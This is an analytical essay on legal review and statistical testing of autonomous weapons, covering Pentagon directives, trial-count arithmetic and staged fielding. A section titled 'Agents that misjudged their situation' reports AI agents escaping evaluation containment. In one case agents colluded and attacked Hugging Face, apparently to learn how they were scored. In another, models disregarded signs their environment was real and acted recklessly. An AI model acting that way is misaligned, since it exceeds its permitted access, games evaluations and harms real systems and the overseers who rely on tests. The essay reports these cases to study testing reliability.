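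The pressure on officials is more worrying than the deadline. They must treat delay as an operational risk, and anyone who refuses a request to use a counter-drone system must explain why in writing to the task force responsible for getting such systems into use. The announcement contains no similar requirement for approvals that turn out to be mistakes. When testing suggests that the risk is low or manageable, officials are to give interim approval, which lets operators use the system before the longer-term documents are finished.

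Hegseth later issued a corrected copy of the memorandum, dated 5 November. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) explains that finished legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel. The new copy also omits a line about coordinating "a fielding review" with the deputy's help. A footnote describes the edit as removing references to the deputy, so the omission does not show that the Pentagon has abolished such reviews. The finished legal reviews now pass through an adviser whose organisation is under orders to remove delays.

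The American policy also uses the word "material", but in a rule about safety. The services need not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a "material change" creates a new risk. Safety reviews deal with hazards such as accidental explosions. The announcement contains no similar rule on when to repeat a legal review.

Sharing reviews makes sense if two copies of a weapon are alike. If two interceptors leave the factory identical and then learn for a month at different bases, a review of one may no longer describe the other. The definition of "configuration" would have to include what each interceptor had learned.

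Even a fast legal review is slow compared with modern software development. The team that tested learned flight software on the X-62A jet changed its code repeatedly over 21 flights. Ten-day legal reviews between flights would have taken 200 days in total. The X-62A was an experiment and needed no such reviews, but an army that wanted to update its munitions every week to counter new decoys would have the same problem. It could send updates without reviews, or it could ask its lawyers to approve some kinds of change in advance.

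### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators already approve some changes in advance. Since the end of 2022, American law has allowed the maker of a medical device to submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes the changes the maker intends, explains how it will test and introduce each one, and assesses the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without applying again. Anything outside the plan needs new permission. For example, the maker of software that finds tumours in scans might retrain it for a new model of scanner, provided the software's accuracy stayed above an agreed level.

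A weapons reviewer could similarly approve the munitions together with a stated range of changes. Changes to steering would suit this approach if a separate, fixed monitor keeps the munitions inside their permitted area. The reviewer could also let the munitions learn new reasons to hold fire. Each would have two programs, an approved, frozen recogniser and a second recogniser that could learn. The munition would attack only if both classified the object as a tank. After the first munition hit an inflatable decoy, the others could learn to ignore inflatables, but they could not learn to attack anything the approved recogniser rejected.

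This is the most promising way to combine review with in-field learning, but it has two disadvantages. An enemy could disguise real tanks as decoys and so teach the munitions not to attack tanks. A munition that rejects one object will also fly on and may strike something else, such as a tractor that the approved recogniser mistakes for a tank. The reviewer can address the second problem by judging the approved recogniser's mistakes over the whole permitted area.

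Approving changes that add new kinds of target is much harder. Before any patient depends on its retrained software, a medical company can test it on thousands of scans that doctors have already diagnosed. The munitions could carry a similar library of images and reject any change that lowered their score. But the library would contain no images of the new object, so a good score would show only that the munitions could still identify familiar ones. Doctors also usually find out later whether a diagnosis was right, and no enemy is trying to mislead them.

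Hua's argument fits best here, because a reviewer who approves a range of changes is predicting that every version within it will comply with IHL. The reviewer can make that prediction with some confidence under a one-way rule, but would otherwise have to guess what the munitions will encounter.

### Reviewing continuously

Reviews could also continue throughout a weapon's life, as Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security argued at the September meeting. They wanted the clause on modified weapons to require "continued compliance" with the law, and suggested that states keep operational logs good enough to reconstruct how a weapon had functioned.

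Regularly comparing a weapon's current software with the approved version would suit guns that defend a base against drones. These guns stay in one place, so engineers can collect their data every evening, make the comparison, and switch off any gun whose software has changed too much. This method would not suit loitering munitions, whose logs are usually destroyed with them. An onboard program could do the checking during the flight, but lawyers would have to review that program as well.

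A small legal staff responsible for hundreds of changing weapons could also end up approving whatever the monitoring software passes. Continuous review works best if the reviewer decides beforehand which measurements will require taking a weapon out of service, so that nobody has to argue for stopping it in the middle of a campaign.

### Unchanged software in a new situation

All these solutions respond to changes in the weapon, but a weapon can also behave differently because its surroundings have changed, as the munitions at the bridge did.

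| What happens | Has the software changed? | Would the rules require a new review? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers send an update that recognises a new decoy | Yes | Yes, if the change is material |
| The munitions revise their own test for decoys in flight | Yes | Arguably, but nobody can carry it out in time |
| The army decides to use munitions approved for open country in a city | No | Yes, because the intended use has changed |
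| A farmer bolts steel plates to a tractor and drives it down an approved road | No | No |

Boothby's point about intended use covers moving the munitions to the city, provided that the people who move them remember the condition and ask a lawyer. Nothing covers an attack on the tractor, because the munitions are running the software that the reviewer approved, on the kind of road and in the kind of weather that the reviewer had in mind. Such an attack would not break a rule about modified weapons, however strictly states worded it.

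The same gap also makes the munitions useful, since unchanged software can respond to situations its designers never saw. Requiring a new review for each such situation would mean a review on almost every mission. The reviewer can narrow the approved conditions, for instance by excluding roads that farmers use, but cannot list everything that might turn up on the remaining roads. Whether the approval was justified therefore depends on how much the tests could reveal about situations the testers did not think of.

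## How much testing can show about a weapon that improvises

Suppose the army flies its bridge munitions over a test range where old tanks stand among tractors, and the munitions pass a tractor on each of 299 flights without attacking one. Testers can then be 95% confident only that the munitions attack fewer than one tractor in a hundred, provided the tractors, the light and everything else resemble those on the range.

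### What a clean record proves

If a munition attacks a tractor with probability p each time it meets one, the chance that it passes n tractors without attacking any is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a test with no attacks, testers solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 to find the value of p that would give this result only 5% of the time. When p is small, the answer is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Testers rule out any higher failure rate because it would have produced at least one attack more than 95% of the time.

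| Independent trials without a failure | Failure rate that testers can rule out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 59 | 5% or more |
| 299 | 1% or more |
| 2,995 | 0.1% or more |
| 29,956 | 0.01% or more |

Showing that the failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many flights. To show by flying alone that an aircraft has less than one serious failure in a billion hours, its makers would need three billion flight hours, or more than 340,000 years, without such a failure. They therefore also analyse the design, which nobody can yet do thoroughly for a large neural network.

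If the munitions attack one tractor during the trials, testers need 473 flights instead of 299 to show a rate below 1%. They will probably also want to fix the fault, and the repaired software will have no test record. Even at a rate of 0.1%, an army that sends 10,000 munitions past tractors would make about ten wrong strikes.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Twelve munitions with identical software that fly past the same tractor in the same evening light give little more information than one. If only 15 of the 299 failure-free flights took place in fog, the failure rate in fog could still be as high as 18%.

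### A million combinations

Besides fog, the conditions that might matter include snow, smoke, dusk, mud on the tank and a dirty lens. Twenty such conditions, each either present or absent, make 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Trying each combination once, at ten minutes a flight, would take about twenty years of nonstop flying.

The number is less alarming than it looks, because many faults depend on only a few conditions. If testers choose the conditions for each flight at random, with each one present half the time, a fault that needs three particular conditions together will appear in about one flight in eight. Eight carefully planned flights are enough to include every pairing of the twenty conditions. But a fault that needs eight conditions at once appears in only one random flight in 256, and there is a 31% chance that 299 flights will miss it. Engineers who know how a machine's parts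 affect one another can often argue that such faults are unlikely, but they have much less basis for saying so about an opaque image recogniser.

Adaptability increases the number of combinations to test. A munition that always flies the same route films the road from one direction, but when a munition chooses its own route, each choice affects what its camera records next. Ten choices between two options during a flight allow 1,024 paths through each combination of conditions, which makes more than a billion cases in all.

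### When use stops resembling the trials

Every figure so far assumes that missions resemble the trials, but an enemy can make sure that they don't. Suppose the munitions mistake a tractor for a tank only when it is pulling a certain kind of trailer at dusk, which happens in one random flight in 10,000. They have a 74% chance of passing 2,995 trials without making this mistake. An enemy who discovers the fault can put such trailers on every road, to waste the munitions or to cause civilian deaths for which the world will blame the attacker. The failure rate at dusk would then be close to 100%, with no change to the software.

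Once a munition learns in flight, its earlier test results no longer apply to it. Testers could instead test the learning itself by putting munitions through many different learning episodes and checking the result of each, with each episode counting as one trial. Showing that fewer than one episode in a hundred produces a version with a failure rate of 1% or more would take 299 episodes with up to 299 flights after each, or up to 89,401 flights in total. That might be possible in a simulator but hardly on a test range.

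Engineers also have to start counting trials again after a software update, but they can recover much of the old evidence more cheaply by running both versions on the same recorded images. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two disagree, so its failure rate can't exceed the old rate plus the rate of disagreement. Nobody has to judge which version is right, so a computer can quickly compare them on thousands of recordings. The method is least useful when the update is meant to change the weapon's decisions, for example to make it ignore a new decoy. Engineers then need new trials of the cases in which its decisions have changed.

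Conditions can also change without anyone trying to fool the weapon. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) points out that armies change their uniforms during a long war, which makes software trained on the old ones less accurate. Outdated data can also cause errors. Early in the 2026 war in Iran, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that its data listed as a military facility. The data was reportedly old, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Testers who always supply correct maps won't learn how a weapon performs with a wrong one.

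Colijn and Podar draw a much stronger conclusion, that people cannot reliably control autonomous weapons and that testing cannot settle the matter, because nobody can measure what they do not know to look for. In one of their scenarios, software ordered to reduce the sound of gunfire starts attacking building sites and fireworks. But their scenarios are invented, and they estimate no failure rates. A tester who ran the software near a building site would find that fault quickly. Their argument is a good reason to treat test results as valid for a limited time, but it doesn't show that new results are worthless.

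### What the American directive requires

The fullest public rules on testing these weapons are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which also covers semi-autonomous weapons. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and take realistic countermeasures. Testers must therefore try to fool the weapon and look for unanticipated behaviour.

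The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It makes one senior official responsible for overseeing the creation of minimum thresholds, and calls for a standard that reflects the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, meaning force against people or objects that nobody meant to attack. Its definition of failure includes "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". Armies have to reduce the risk to an "acceptable" level while still achieving the mission, since they could minimize it only by never attacking.

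After the first round of operational testing, any further change to a weapon needs appropriate tests to make sure its critical safety features still work. Testers must look for new "operating states", the conditions the system can be in, and examine each one. If a change alters how the weapon moves from one state to another, they may have to repeat operational tests of the whole system. This is similar to Taddeo and Blanchard's distinction between states and transition rules. A weapon that learned during a mission could change its transition rules when nobody was able to run the tests.

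The military must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for new tests, a requirement the Geneva proposals on legal review omit. For example, an army would need to retest the munitions after the enemy introduced inflatable decoys, even if nobody had changed the software.

For weapons that need the Pentagon's senior review, officials must check before fielding that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. This makes it easier for an army to learn between missions, but it can't correct munitions that have already lost contact. The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review for urgent military need. The waiver clause doesn't mention the testing rules, which appear elsewhere in the text.

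It is hard to judge how well all this works. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it has applied the directive to specific weapons.

### The order to rewrite it

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mainly about adopting AI faster, includes President Trump's order of 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for rigorous testing. It gave officials 120 days to write standard methods for testing AI in national security, and it envisages a test range for such systems if Congress pays for one.

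Under its definitions, a robust system has to keep performing in a variety of circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions. No number of trials within those conditions could establish that. Controllability means that people can monitor a system and correct it when necessary, which nobody could do for the jammed munitions at the bridge. If the revised directive applied that definition to weapons without exception, it would rule out the missions for which armies most want autonomy.

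Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and Marine Corps veteran, objected within a week. In a letter to Hegseth dated 12 June, Gallego (2026) warned that an update that weakened safeguards or rushed reviews would risk friendly fire and civilian deaths. An adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into such an incident so that the country where it happened would close its bases or airspace to American forces. As the example of the trailer at dusk shows, an enemy might need to change very little. Gallego asked what would protect American troops and foreign civilians, whether the Pentagon had studied the danger of deliberate manipulation, and whether allies knew about autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory. He requested answers by 26 June. Within a week of sending the letter, he told NOTUS he had heard nothing from Hegseth's office.

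Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, is less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first and that the existing text was written to suit new technology. Armies have a strong reason to avoid weapons that might kill their own soldiers, but a weaker one to count mistakes that kill strangers out of sight. Horowitz still wants Congress to make human judgement over the use of force a legal requirement.

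The 90 days ended on 3 September. By early December the Pentagon did not seem to have published a revised directive, so the 2023 text was still the latest public version. The Pentagon may have finished a new one without releasing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April.

### Who runs the tests

Congress created the Pentagon's operational testing office in 1983 so that the services would not be the only judges of their own weapons. Under the 2023 directive, the office oversees the standards for realistic testing, approves test plans for the largest programmes and directs data collection after a weapon's first operational tests. It has become much smaller since May 2025, when Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff roughly in half, to 46. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang,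 2026).

Much of the testing of autonomous weapons is moving to organisations whose job is to get them into service. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the Pentagon's new office for unmanned systems handles development testing, while a joint task force for autonomous warfare handles operational testing, training and deployment. Project Agincourt is the effort to set up Hegseth's Autonomous Warfare Command. People who will use a weapon in battle have good reasons to test it properly, but a task force that both tests and deploys drones will be under pressure when a trial goes badly.

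Monitoring after deployment looks weak as well. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors questioned officials on ten AI projects, some of which help identify targets. Six said their teams had found risks in using the system in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor it continuously once it was in use. The division that teaches the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but had hired three by February 2026. Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Still, without monitoring, the military is unlikely to notice when a weapon's behavior no longer matches its test results.

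The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would write much of the directive's testing regime into law. It would make the shrinking testing office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as anticipated against adversaries who adapt. It would also create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The register would be especially useful here because near misses reveal faults that a count of wrong strikes would leave out. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed a different version in July and that the Senate had not voted on the committee's bill by mid-November. Both bills will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress agrees on a compromise.

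### Agents that misjudged their situation

In the summer of 2026, AI companies learned that a test can fail to contain the system being tested. The cases involved software agents, not weapons. A software agent is an AI model that plans and carries out steps on a computer towards a goal someone has given it.

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation was scored.

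*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

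The paratroopers on Sicily improvised well because they were right about where they were and whom they were fighting. When a subordinate misunderstands the situation, its initiative does more damage the more capable it is, since a less capable agent would have failed to break in. The testers also misunderstood the situation, because they believed they had sealed off the test.

A frozen image recogniser cannot make this mistake because it has no concept of a test or a mission, but software that plans an attack might. CSIS wants the directive to cover such software, including programs that assign targets to drones. This kind of software is the most likely to treat a trial and a battle differently. If it did, the trials would no longer be a fair sample of missions, and flying more of them would not help. Colijn and Podar fear something worse, that a system will behave well only while people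 are watching. The four Anthropic cases show that whether a model classifies a situation as real can affect what it does, but they are not evidence of this worse problem.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Earlier in the year Anthropic had argued with the Pentagon over whether models like Claude were ready to control weapons. On 9 January Hegseth told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly in February that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that today's leading AI systems were not reliable enough to run them.

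The Pentagon said it did not want to build weapons that operated without human involvement and only wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. In its view, a supplier should not decide which lawful missions the military carries out. A defence official later told NOTUS that responsibility for using any AI tool lawfully lies with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

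The two sides were partly answering different questions, since Anthropic was talking about reliability and the Pentagon about who has the authority to judge it. An elected government has a strong claim to that authority. But a manufacturer may know better than anyone how its product fails, and a use can be legal even if the product isn't fit for it. Neither side gave a failure rate in its statement or said what rate would be good enough, so outsiders couldn't check who was right about reliability.

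The Pentagon later designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hoodline's *trump fast tracks military ai vows it will not trample rights* (2026) reports that a federal judge temporarily blocked both the designation and an order that had stopped agencies from using the company's products. In October, Anthropic was asking the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. Companies usually do this after a smaller panel of judges has ruled against them.

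The June memorandum favours the Pentagon's position. It calls for contracts under which no company can disable, degrade or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that a company could not withdraw a model even if it had safety concerns about its use. Such contracts would stop a supplier from silently replacing the version that testers examined, but a supplier who discovered a dangerous fault would have to persuade the government to act on it.

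### The case for fielding these weapons anyway

Defenders of autonomous weapons can accept the arithmetic above and still want to field them. No army has ever had proof that a weapon would work in every combination of conditions, and waiting for better evidence also has drawbacks. CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia already uses fully autonomous drones in Ukraine and learns from each attack. It recommends that American forces experiment now in their own exercises, review the systems' behavior after each mission, and widen their autonomy step by step.

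Staged fielding of this kind limits the harm while the evidence is thin. An army could first use the munitions against ships far from any coast, then on empty steppe, and only then on roads near villages. It could also keep a person in charge of each attack at first. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drones can carry out an entire mission but reportedly still need an operator's consent to strike. If the army recorded every target the software proposed, it could count each one an operator rejected as a wrong strike prevented. A few thousand of these records would provide more evidence than most test programmes could afford to collect.

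The records from staged fielding can be misleading or incomplete, however. Operators under pressure may approve bad proposals, which then look like successes, and a drone that needs an operator's consent produces no records when the enemy jams its link. Good results at one stage are also weak evidence about the next. Three thousand error-free attacks on the steppe include no tests in villages. Staged fielding works only if officers treat each stage as a new test and do not skip the hard ones because of a good record in easy conditions.

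Military services can also pool their test results. ExecutiveGov reports that under Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum, approvers must use test results that another service or agency has already accepted when commanders face the same threat. Two services that have each run 150 trials without a failure can then count 300, but only if the weapon, software and conditions were the same.

A simulator can fly the munitions a million times in a night, and the directive requires such tools for retesting wherever feasible. A million simulated flights without a failure would show that the failure rate in the simulator is below three in a million. To apply that to the real world, testers have to know how often real flights turn out differently. Suppose they fly 299 real missions, repeat each in the simulator, and get the same result every time. This shows that the two disagree less than 1% of the time,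 so the testers' limit on the real failure rate is still about 1%. If testers only count passes and failures, simulation can't give a tighter limit than the real flights used to check it.

Simulators are still very useful for finding faults. They can search the million combinations for the few that confuse the munitions, and testers can use their real flights to check those. The X-62A jet flew somewhat differently from its simulations, and its engineers could correct for that because they also flew the real aircraft.

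MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes the heads of Project Agincourt as writing that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity. Combat data is the best evidence about an adapting enemy, but it is badly incomplete because a jammed munition that explodes sends nothing back. Suppose an army learns the outcome of 600 attacks out of 1,000 and finds no mistakes. If 5% of the other 400 went wrong, 20 wrong strikes went uncounted. The unobserved attacks are also those in which the munitions operated with the least human control. Using combat as a test puts the people who live nearby at risk, so an army that relies on combat data should at least send someone afterwards to find out what its munitions hit.

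The defenders' most persuasive argument is that an autonomous weapon only has to be better than the alternatives, not perfect. Shells scatter, pilots misidentify vehicles, and tired soldiers shoot at the wrong people. If the existing way of stopping a column strikes the wrong object 5% of the time, 59 trials without such an error, a number an army can afford, are enough to show that the munitions do better.

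Comparing autonomous weapons with existing ones requires testing both in the same conditions, and a difference is harder to detect when both rarely make mistakes. If a drone crew makes a mistake 2% of the time and autonomous munitions 1%, testers would need roughly 1,800 trials of each for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Average error rates also don't show whether a fleet of identical munitions might make its mistakes all at once.

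How strong the test record must be at the bridge therefore depends on what else the commander could use. Munitions that have passed 59 relevant trials may well be the more careful choice if the only alternative is to shell all four roads, including the one through the village. But 59 trials are not nearly enough to justify choosing them over a drone crew with a fibre-optic cable that is within reach of the column.
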